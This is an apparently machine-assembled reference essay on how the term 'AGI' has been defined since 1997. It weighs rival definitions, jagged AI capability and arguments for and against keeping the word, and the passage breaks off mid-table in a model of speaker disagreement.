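# Is "AGI" a useful term, and what would a replacement need to capture?

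## What "AGI" refers to and what a shorthand has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers, companies, investors and governments all use the term, but they disagree about which tasks count, which people the AI has to match, and how closely.

For years this hardly mattered, because no system came near any version of the idea, but by 2026 it did. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first promoted the term, tried the same model. He found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark, according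 to George Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observed in a 2026 essay that serious people were claiming AGI already existed while others put it a decade or more away.

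Some of this disagreement is about what the systems can do, but a good deal of it isn't. Two people can watch a model complete the same tasks, accept the same test scores, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Breadth and level

AGI is easiest to understand by contrast with narrow AI, which is a system built for one task or a few, such as playing chess, filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in most or all respects. The three terms mix two scales, breadth (how many tasks a system can do) and level (how well it does them), so they aren't three steps on a single scale. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them to attempt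 almost anything in writing.

Both scales are continuous, as Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, so they do not determine where AGI begins. He thinks the human level is the natural place for the line. AI with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The two views are compatible, because reaching the human level may greatly change employers' hiring decisions even if nothing special happens to the AI's abilities at that point.

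In practice, people conflate breadth and level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. The meaning of "superintelligence" has shifted too. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Wang argues that if a model can do this, raw intelligence no longer limits it in other fields. He may be right, but a proof is direct evidence of level in one subject and only indirect evidence of breadth.

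### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to make at least seven choices, and most short definitions leave several of them open.

One is the comparator, meaning the people a system is measured against. Todd argues that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. He describes a Google DeepMind scheme in which "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "expert" AGI the 90th. The same system might beat the median adult at drafting a will but lose to the median solicitor. A commenter on Todd's essay added that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more again with mathematical software. So a comparator also has to specify the tools and time people get.

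Definitions of AGI also differ in the range of tasks they cover and in whether they include physical work. These are separate choices, although writers often make them together. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Later definitions left out physical tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the change in Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, she said, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. For a digital tool that could do most human labour, this choice determines whether nursing, plumbing and cooking count against it or fall outside the definition.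 The range of cognitive tasks is also unsettled, and may or may not include planning, persuading a hostile customer and judging one's own confidence.

Definitions of AGI are also ambiguous when they use words such as "most", "nearly all" or "a wide range". The DeepMind scheme defines its levels carefully, but Scientific American noted that it did not specify which tasks to test or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. The result can also depend on whether one counts kinds of job or the workers who do them. If a system can do six out of ten kinds of job, but those six employ only a third of all workers, it can do most kinds of job but only a minority of the work people are employed to do.

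A definition can also be based on performance or on the ability to learn. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines AGI as a system that efficiently picks up skills from outside its training data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly thinks intelligence shows in what you do when you don't already know the answer. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* presents LeCun's view alongside that of Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. Vinyals said in May 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience. These two judgments are consistent if the first is about performance and the second about learning.

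Some definitions of AGI also require autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". One objection to reading too much into the Riemann proof also relies on autonomy. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued that if AGI had arrived, the process would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. But human experts often take guidance from colleagues, so the objection works only if the definition of AGI already requires autonomy.

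The last choice is whether to define AGI by capability or by actual use. Some people hold that today's models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Todd doubts this, and adds that if nobody has built the harness, AGI isn't here yet. He also reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. That decision would depend partly on cost and reliability, which a test of skill alone can leave out.

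### Jagged capability

These choices would matter much less if machines improved evenly across abilities. Toner recalls that it once seemed possible for AI to progress from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. A machine on that path would meet all the rival definitions at about the same time, so nobody would need to settle which was correct.

AI capability has instead been jagged, meaning that a system exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. In early 2026, Todd described models that knew more languages than any human but were worse than almost everyone at managing a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. His list is a snapshot, since the specific gaps change quickly, but the unevenness was still an issue that November. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean,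 a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same article acknowledged that such models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

LeCun asked how there could be superintelligence without fully autonomous driving, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reported replies that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. These replies weaken his example more than his argument, because he also said that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

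Because AI's abilities are jagged, different definitions of "AGI" can be met years apart. A definition that requires every task on a list is met only when AI matches the chosen comparator on the last of them, while one that requires most tasks is met once AI has matched it on more than half. Suppose AI first matches people at proving theorems in year 1, writing software in year 2, answering customers in year 3, running a month-long project in year 8 and plumbing in year 15, and never loses an ability once it has it. A definition that requires most of these tasks is met in year 3, one that requires all the cognitive tasks is met in year 8, and one that requires all five is met in year 15. If AI first matched people at all five tasks in the same year, all three definitions would be met that year.

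So the definitions differed all along, and jagged progress revealed differences that smooth progress would have hidden. A system with a jagged profile can still count as AGI on some definitions. In spring 2026 Brockman said he expected AGI that was "still going to be jagged" but would meet a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task done on a computer, as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. On that view, a system's abilities can be as uneven as you like, provided the weakest ones meet that standard.

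### Vagueness and ambiguity

The term "AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. A vague word has no sharp boundary. Everyone knows roughly what "tall" means, for example, but no exact height separates tall people from the rest. An ambiguous word has several meanings. "Bank" can mean a place that holds money or the side of a river, and measurement can't settle which one a speaker means.

Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold, which is a description of vagueness. The article also describes ambiguity, separating four things that people call AGI: the ability to reason, the ability to act effectively in the world, inner experience, and moral and social behaviour. A system might clearly be able to reason and clearly lack inner experience.

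Vagueness and ambiguity have different remedies. Vagueness can be fixed with a cutoff, such as the 50th percentile of skilled workers on 90% of a list of tasks. The cutoff may be arbitrary, but people can use it. To fix ambiguity, the speaker has to say which meaning is intended, because a precise cutoff on the wrong meaning doesn't help. Ambiguity is also harder to notice in "AGI" than in "bank", because the senses of "AGI" are closely related and a confused listener takes longer to catch on. Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing the same thing, when one means an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third a conscious replica of the human brain.

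### Two uses and five tests

How much vagueness and ambiguity matter depends on how the speaker uses the word. Some speakers use "AGI" to indicate a direction, towards much more capable AI, without intending an exact line. Vagueness does little harm in this use. Ambiguity also did little harm for a long time, because every definition lay in the same direction from the systems that existed then. Toner argues that current systems have passed some definitions and fall well short of others, so the word no longer indicates a single direction.

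When "AGI" is used as a milestone, reaching it is supposed to have a consequence, such as fulfilling a forecast, ending a contractual right or triggering a policy. Everyone concerned therefore needs to agree on the threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that a model around now would "cross most people's AGI threshold", but a threshold that varies from person to person has no single crossing date. Forecasts have the same problem. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has spoken of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Both have said two to three years, though Amodei said it in January 2025, and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) rightly cautions that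 their definitions differ.

The five tests below describe what a good shorthand does, so that "AGI" and its possible replacements can be judged by the same criteria. The tests are this reference's own, not an established standard.

1. Shared meaning: the listener thinks of the same thing as the speaker.
2. Economy: the term saves words. An abbreviation that needs a paragraph of explanation each time has saved nothing.
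3. Agreement in application: people who know the same facts about a system can agree on whether the term applies to it.
4. Support for inference: what people go on to conclude from the term really follows from its meaning.
5. Neutrality: the wording does not settle a dispute that ought to be settled by evidence.

The fourth test is the easiest to overlook. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told an interviewer in early 2026 that AGI had been achieved, but R&D World reports that his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone could accept Huang's definition and agree that a system meets it without learning anything about whether AI can do most people's jobs.

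The term "AGI" is not neutral about whether general intelligence exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities that can work against one another. She may be wrong, but her position is awkward to state with a term that includes "general intelligence".

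No term is likely to do equally well on all five. A speaker who wants agreement in application has to specify the comparator, the tasks and the share of those tasks required, which takes more words. Economy and a rough shared meaning are enough when the term names a direction. For a milestone, agreement in application and support for inference matter most, so a longer phrase may be worth using.

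## What people have meant by AGI since 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper by Mark Gubrud. He warned that self-replicating machines and automated factories might let rival states rearm within days, which would tempt each of them to strike first. AI mattered to his argument because people get tired and make mistakes, which limits how fast a country can produce weapons and fight. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or the armed forces would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

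This definition was about replacing people at work. Gubrud added that the systems need not be conscious or have any other ability their job did not require. He expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence. Even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people from the start, he argued, because it would never need a break and its owners could copy it without giving each copy 20 years of education.

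The term spread from a separate coinage a few years later. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects in about 2002. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

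The publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) dates the hardcover to November 2006 and the copyright to 2007, though Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of research had never had a name and that they were now giving it one. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* says the term was coined in the mid-20th century, but the phrase is newer than the ambition, which goes back to the start of AI research in the 1950s.

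### The names it replaced

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, already used the term "strong AI" for thinking machines. Goertzel objected to it because its natural opposite is "weak AI", which he thought needlessly insulted the builders of systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He also objected that philosophers, following John Searle, already used "strong AI" for the idea that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" avoided both problems and recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

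Another predecessor was "human-level AI", a phrase associated with John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, two early leaders in AI. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, asked how much the new field owed to that older discussion. Goertzel replied that he had deliberately not built on it, because the earlier writers tended to tie the goal to a particular method and he wanted a community open to any method. Some individuals did bring older ideas with them, such as Selmer Bringsjord, whose logic-based work drew on McCarthy's.

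The change from "human-level" to "general" also shifted the emphasis from a program's level of ability to its breadth. Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, described a program that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that runs itself, with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. This description does not require the program to be as good as a person at any particular task. The chapter later used human intelligence as a rough guide and listed abilities such as learning from teachers and improving at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

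The two founding texts already defined AGI differently. Gubrud compared the machine with the human brain and thought consciousness irrelevant. Pennachin and Goertzel left out that comparison but included something like an inner life. A factory controller that outperformed every human manager but felt nothing would meet Gubrud's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's, if theirs is read literally.

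The editors also knew that the name had weaknesses. They wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general" and that most people, for example, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. Goertzel later wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody is entirely clear about what "intelligence" means. This is close to Gopnik's objection that general intelligence does not exist, but Goertzel answered that some systems can still be more general than others, which is enough to contrast them with narrow AI.

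### A banner and a slight

Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Their colleagues were training computers to master single tasks, as in the famous case of Deep Blue, and seemed to have lost sight of broadly capable machines. Pennachin and Goertzel likewise called AGI the original focus of AI, which most researchers had given up because it was so hard. By then, they wrote, work on it had a bad reputation, like work on perpetual motion machines.

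The term "AGI" helped by giving researchers a respectable name for their ambitions. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many had kept quiet about wanting to build AGI for fear of damaging their reputations. He discovered how many researchers shared this ambition at a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, and an annual conference began in 2008. He believes these efforts had a serious effect, though he concedes that nobody can know how the field would have developed without them.

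Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and is now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that "AGI" was "a pejorative". She thought the term arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, and made the second group's narrower aims look frivolous. She added that some of those aims, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

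The 2007 book partly supports her, since it ranks one kind of research above another. Goertzel and Pennachin contrasted their subject with "run-of-the-mill" AI research, and opened the preface with a quotation in which Marvin Minsky called existing programs "dumb specialists". Yet they also praised some narrow programs as extremely successful, and they chose a milder name than "Real AI" or "strong AI", which Goertzel had rejected partly for belittling other people's work.

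The ranking also made the two groups' aims look more different than they were. Brooks, a roboticist who has written a history of the field on his blog, thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years. Someone who worked on chess or speech recognition in the 1990s may have shared Goertzel's goal but thought that working on smaller problems was the way to reach it.

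### The definitions compared

Later definitions differ in most of the ways described in the first section. The definitions below from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Chollet come from a list that Toner compiled. Two more come from *AGI* (2025), a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article about AI and war on the Marine Corps University's website.

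| Who | Core wording | Comparator | Tasks | Physical work | Learning and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" | The human brain | Almost any industrial or military task that needs a mind | Included where it needs a mind | Must acquire knowledge; autonomy not stated |
| Pennachin and Goertzel, 2007 | "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" | None | "A variety" | Not stated | Both required |
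| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "Humans" | Most valuable work | Not stated | Autonomy required |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | "Humans" | Not stated | Not stated | Neither stated |
| Google DeepMind | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | "Humans" | Most cognitive tasks | Left out | Neither stated |
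| Hassabis | "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | "Humans" | All cognitive abilities | Left out | Learning implied |
| Chollet | "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | None | New skills | Not stated | Efficient learning required |
| METR, 2025 | "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level" | Experts | Vast majority of non-physical work | Left out | Must handle months-long projects |
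| *Strong Artificial Intelligence* | "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" | "Humans" | All relevant or useful domains | Not stated | Neither stated |

The comparator is the vaguest part, since most of these definitions refer only to "humans" without specifying which ones. METR's is the only definition in the table that does, although Google DeepMind's separate scheme of levels also specifies a group, skilled adults.

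Neither the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter nor Hassabis's is simply a stricter version of the other, because a system could meet either one without meeting the other. A system that outperforms people at most paid work without supervision, but cannot form lasting memories, would meet the charter's definition. It would fail Hassabis's because it lacks one human cognitive capability. A system with every human cognitive capability at the level of an ordinary adult would meet Hassabis's definition but not the charter's, which requires a system to outperform people.

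Some people define AGI by its economic results. METR mentions one definition based on $100 billion in profits and another, from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, based on economic growth of 10% a year. A highly capable system that few people bought, or that the law kept out of most workplaces, would meet neither definition.

### Industry, academia and futurists

Some of these differences follow people's communities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, which is what a company's customers would buy. Academic definitions more often concern cognition or learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that uses a psychological theory of human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Goertzel and other futurists have focused more on machines that direct themselves,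 and they expected such machines to surpass people one day.

But the communities overlapped from the start. The 2007 book included a mathematical theory of general intelligence by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, and a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI. Legg proposed the book's title, collected definitions of intelligence with Hutter, co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its scheme of levels. Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, used the term on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, according to an account on the website of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The term therefore entered industry through people who already belonged to the circle that had chosen it.

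People within each community disagree as much as the communities do with each other. Among futurists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller wrote of "high-level machine intelligence", which could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is much closer to the one in OpenAI's charter than to Pennachin and Goertzel's. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. A model that needs most of the internet for its training would not meet that standard, however much work it can do.

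Academics disagree about whether AGI can be defined. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, wrote a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he says a central argument of the book is that nobody can define AGI and that it will probably never be a useful concept.

In industry, two senior figures at Google disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Hassabis thinks it is a few years away. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He reasoned that predicting the next word of any text requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that does it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.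 They require breadth but not a high level of performance, so their view is closer to the 2007 book's than to Hassabis's.

OpenAI alone has described AGI in several ways, so knowing that a statement comes from OpenAI doesn't settle which meaning applies. Its founding announcement in December 2015, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, used the older phrase "human-level AI". Its 2018 charter set the higher standard of outperforming people at most, but not all, valuable work. Elsewhere the company wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Scientific American reported that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

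Measuring how common each meaning is would require large samples of text, and the studies here give only a partial answer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a semi-automated analysis of news coverage, reports that "AGI" usually means AI that performs a wide range of human tasks as well as people do, but sometimes extends to consciousness or to intelligence far beyond the human level. The study's dataset may have missed articles that mention AGI but not ordinary AI.

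Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey of that size in arguing that AGI has no shared referent, meaning no single thing that all its users are talking about. The survey does show that the meaning of "intelligence" is unsettled, but the definitions are of intelligence, not AGI, and many of them could describe the same ability in different ways.

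### Physical work drops out

Over time, definitions of AGI stopped covering physical work. According to Science News, AGI first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car, then one that could do whatever a person does at a computer, and more recently one that could do most of the economically valuable computer work.

The dated texts support the general direction but not such neat steps. Minsky described his car-greasing machine in 1970, before the term existed. Gubrud's 1997 definition covers mines, factories and aircraft, but the AI replaces the human brain that runs them, and he treated robots and machine tools separately. In 2007 Pennachin and Goertzel described a "software program", and thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a humanlike body to pass for a person in a conversation about ageing or having the flu. So by 2007 the people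 who popularised the term no longer required manual skill.

OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't clearly fit the sequence either. Its phrase "most economically valuable work" isn't limited to work at a computer, and much valuable work is physical, though OpenAI may have meant only digital work. Two later definitions explicitly exclude physical work. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme rates systems on "nonphysical tasks", and METR's 2025 definition covers only "non-physical work".

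METR also lists robots that could do virtually all physical tasks among the things AGI might lead to. Physical work has thus moved from the definition of AGI to its predicted consequences. Someone who hears that AGI will automate all labour may not realise that the claim includes a further prediction about robotics.

Mitchell's explanation is that people changed their wording because machines kept struggling with objects. This is plausible and fits the dates, but it doesn't appear in the definitions themselves.

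### From general to superhuman

Many people now use "AGI" to mean AI that is better than people, while others use it to mean AI that is merely general. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel have both complained about this or something close to it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses both "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every useful domain.

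The written record does not show a standard meaning for AGI. Gubrud wrote "rival or surpass" in 1997, Pennachin and Goertzel set no human level in 2007, and OpenAI wrote "outperform" in 2018. The superhuman sense was there from the beginning, though it may well have become more common since. One reader of Toner's essay did remember a fairly standard meaning. He commented that about ten years ago, AGI meant a system as good as the average person at everything people do, and superintelligence meant one that could match the whole of humanity.

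Other people lowered the requirements for AGI during the same years. In 2023 Google DeepMind's researchers classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", a level that requires only performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 that year. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people then largely agreed on what GPT-4 had done and argued mainly about whether it counted as general intelligence. Across these texts, the meaning of "AGI" widened to include everything from an ordinary chatbot to an intellect far beyond any person's.

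### Executives step back from the word

In August 2025 Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term". An article on the site Digitpatrox reports similar remarks from other executives. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said he tended to avoid conversations about AGI. Nadella complained of hype and called companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Several firms had meanwhile begun to use their own labels.

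In these remarks, Altman was assessing whether the word is useful, Dean was describing his own habits, and Nadella was objecting to companies judging for themselves whether they have reached AGI. Earlier that year, Nadella had also proposed his own test, the 10% growth rate. Someone can think AGI is a meaningful goal and still find it absurd for a company to declare its own success.

Several executives distanced themselves from the term in 2025, but the industry kept using it. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) called AGI "a rallying cry for leading AI labs" that guided research plans, marketing and policy debates. In March 2026, Huang claimed that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). In September 2026, 13 months after Altman's remark, OpenAI announced Astra with a welcome to "the AGI era".

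### Motives on the record and motives inferred

Critics often attribute these changes to money. Goertzel admitted to this motive in the early years, telling Muehlhauser that when he began promoting the idea, a main goal was to make it easier to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. His fellow organiser Bruce Klein, who had struggled to raise money from investors, decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general, which led to the 2006 workshop.

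For the large companies, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each tailor their definition of AGI to their own roadmap. It is easier to check whether a definition suits a company's plans than to establish that the company chose it for that reason, because a firm that sincerely believed AGI meant doing paid work would also plan to build systems that do paid work.

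Gizmodo's *Will 2026 be the year that the AI industry stops crowing* explains the change of language in 2025 more bluntly, by saying that large language models cannot reach AGI. OpenAI's return to the word in 2026 fits this poorly, since Astra did not come from a different line of research. Companies may drop the word when the goal looks distant and return to it when they have something to sell, but this would explain both using and avoiding the word equally well, so neither choice is evidence for it.

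The strongest sign of a financial interest is the contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI tied to profits. Nadella was referring to that definition when he said, as quoted by Digitpatrox, that AGI would not be achieved "anytime soon".

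## The arguments for and against keeping a shared term

People have used "AGI" to mean many different things, but that alone doesn't mean they should stop using it. Critics raise three objections that need separate answers. Some think the term has outlived its usefulness, others that nobody could define it properly, and others that it distorts research and politics.

### The case for a shared word

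Suppose an economist and a software engineer disagree about when a digital tool will be able to do most human labour, and about whether it would need a robot body. They need a name for the tool to have that argument, and "AGI" is short and already in use. Todd, who wants people to be more precise wherever they can, admits that the precise alternatives are less catchy and that almost all search traffic goes to "AI" and "AGI". But the term is mostly convenient for people who already follow the subject, since by his account only about 10% of the public know what the letters stand for.

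Spelling out the meaning each time takes too many words. Togelius, who thinks the term is "lazy and misleading", nevertheless wrote down the most defensible definition he could. By his definition, an AGI could do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that involve handling the physical world. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and its speed, cost and quality would be competitive with those of an average human professional. Repeating all that in every sentence of a conversation would be impractical, so people usually state the definition once and then use an abbreviation.

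Replacing "AGI" with a longer description, such as "AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks", also doesn't guarantee that people will understand each other. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tries to avoid "AGI" because she thinks it "practically begs to be watered down". But in January 2026 she complained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people.

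A useful word also doesn't need a precise boundary. Toner herself gives love, life, justice and freedom as examples of fuzzy concepts that are still useful. In an online discussion titled *AGI is Here*, one participant argued that using a word correctly means using it so that the intended audience understands. Another replied that "AGI" exists as a contrast to narrow AI, so some proposed definitions are wrong. These points are compatible because a word with a vague boundary can still exclude many things. For example, nobody who knows the term "AGI" would apply it to a spam filter.

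The best evidence that the term can still be useful is that two camps with opposing views of AI's future agreed on a definition. One camp wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The other consists of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed to use "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, act autonomously and work together at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

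With that settled, both camps found they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. The shared term let them identify their remaining disagreement, which was about how likely that was and how it might happen.

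However, they had to define the term first, and they noted that different meanings of "strong AGI" had already caused "substantial confusion". The example therefore supports using a term that people define in each document, but it is weaker support for using "AGI" without a definition.

Todd has another reason for not giving the word up too easily. He argues that if people insist today's systems are already AGI, listeners will conclude that AGI can't be a big deal, since the world looks much as it did before. He expects truly general AI to change things far more, and he wants people to have some warning. Togelius objects to the word because it alarms people. He says that to many people "AGI" sounds like something that will replace them, and that a threat is a bad way to start an honest discussion. Whether the alarm is useful depends on whether the prediction behind it is correct, which is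 a reason to argue for the prediction openly rather than rely on the word to imply it.

### Toner's argument from distance

Toner does not object to vagueness in itself. She compares AGI to a cloud of related ideas. When someone points at a distant cloud, everyone looks in the same direction, even if each person is looking at a different part. In the early 2000s, AI was still far from meeting any definition of AGI, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant.

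She then argues that the best current systems already fall within the range of things people mean by "AGI", so the term now points different listeners in different directions. She concludes that it no longer gives people a rough shared direction, which is the one thing vague words do well.

Toner thinks this happened as early as 2022, because the original ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post responding to her essay, accepts the argument but puts the date at November 2025, when the post's author thinks AI began to do real economic work. The dates differ by three years, apparently because Toner is thinking about generality and the post's author about paid work.

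Toner would replace "AGI" in both of its uses. She thinks people who mean a milestone should name the development they expect to change the world and explain why, and people who mean a direction can just say that AI still has a long way to go.

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that "AGI" is not incoherent just because it becomes more ambiguous as AI gets closer to it. He compared the approach to AGI with driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver can head there without knowing exactly where it starts, and passengers who disagree near the edge about whether they have arrived would still agree that the place exists.

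The Bay Area comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI must be a meaningless idea because people can't agree whether it is here. It is a weaker answer to Toner, who claims that the word has become unhelpful, not that it is incoherent. Both could be right. The passengers' concept of the Bay Area is sensible, but "we're nearly in the Bay Area" still tells a friend waiting in Oakland very little about when they will arrive.

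AGI also differs from the Bay Area because AI might meet the different definitions of AGI many years apart. The cities of the Bay Area are close together, so people who disagree about whether they have arrived can settle it by driving a little further.

### How often two speakers would disagree

A simple model shows how disagreement over whether a system is AGI grows and fades. Suppose every speaker judges the same system, and a share *p* say it is AGI while the rest say it isn't. Two speakers picked at random from a large population then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because the chance that the first says yes and the second says no is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same.

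This measure of disagreement is zero if nobody counts the system as AGI, 18% if 10% of people do, and at its maximum of 50% if half do. It then falls to 18% when 90% do and to zero when everybody does. This fits both Toner's point that disagreement is greatest in the middle and Irving's point that it eventually goes away.

How long the middle lasts depends on how uneven AI's capabilities are. In the earlier example, AI matched people at five tasks in different years, so it met three definitions of AGI in years 3, 8 and 15. Suppose a third of speakers hold each definition and all of them know the facts.

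| Period | Definitions met | Share who say "AGI" | Chance that two speakers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Years 3 to 8 | Most tasks | 1/3 | 44% |
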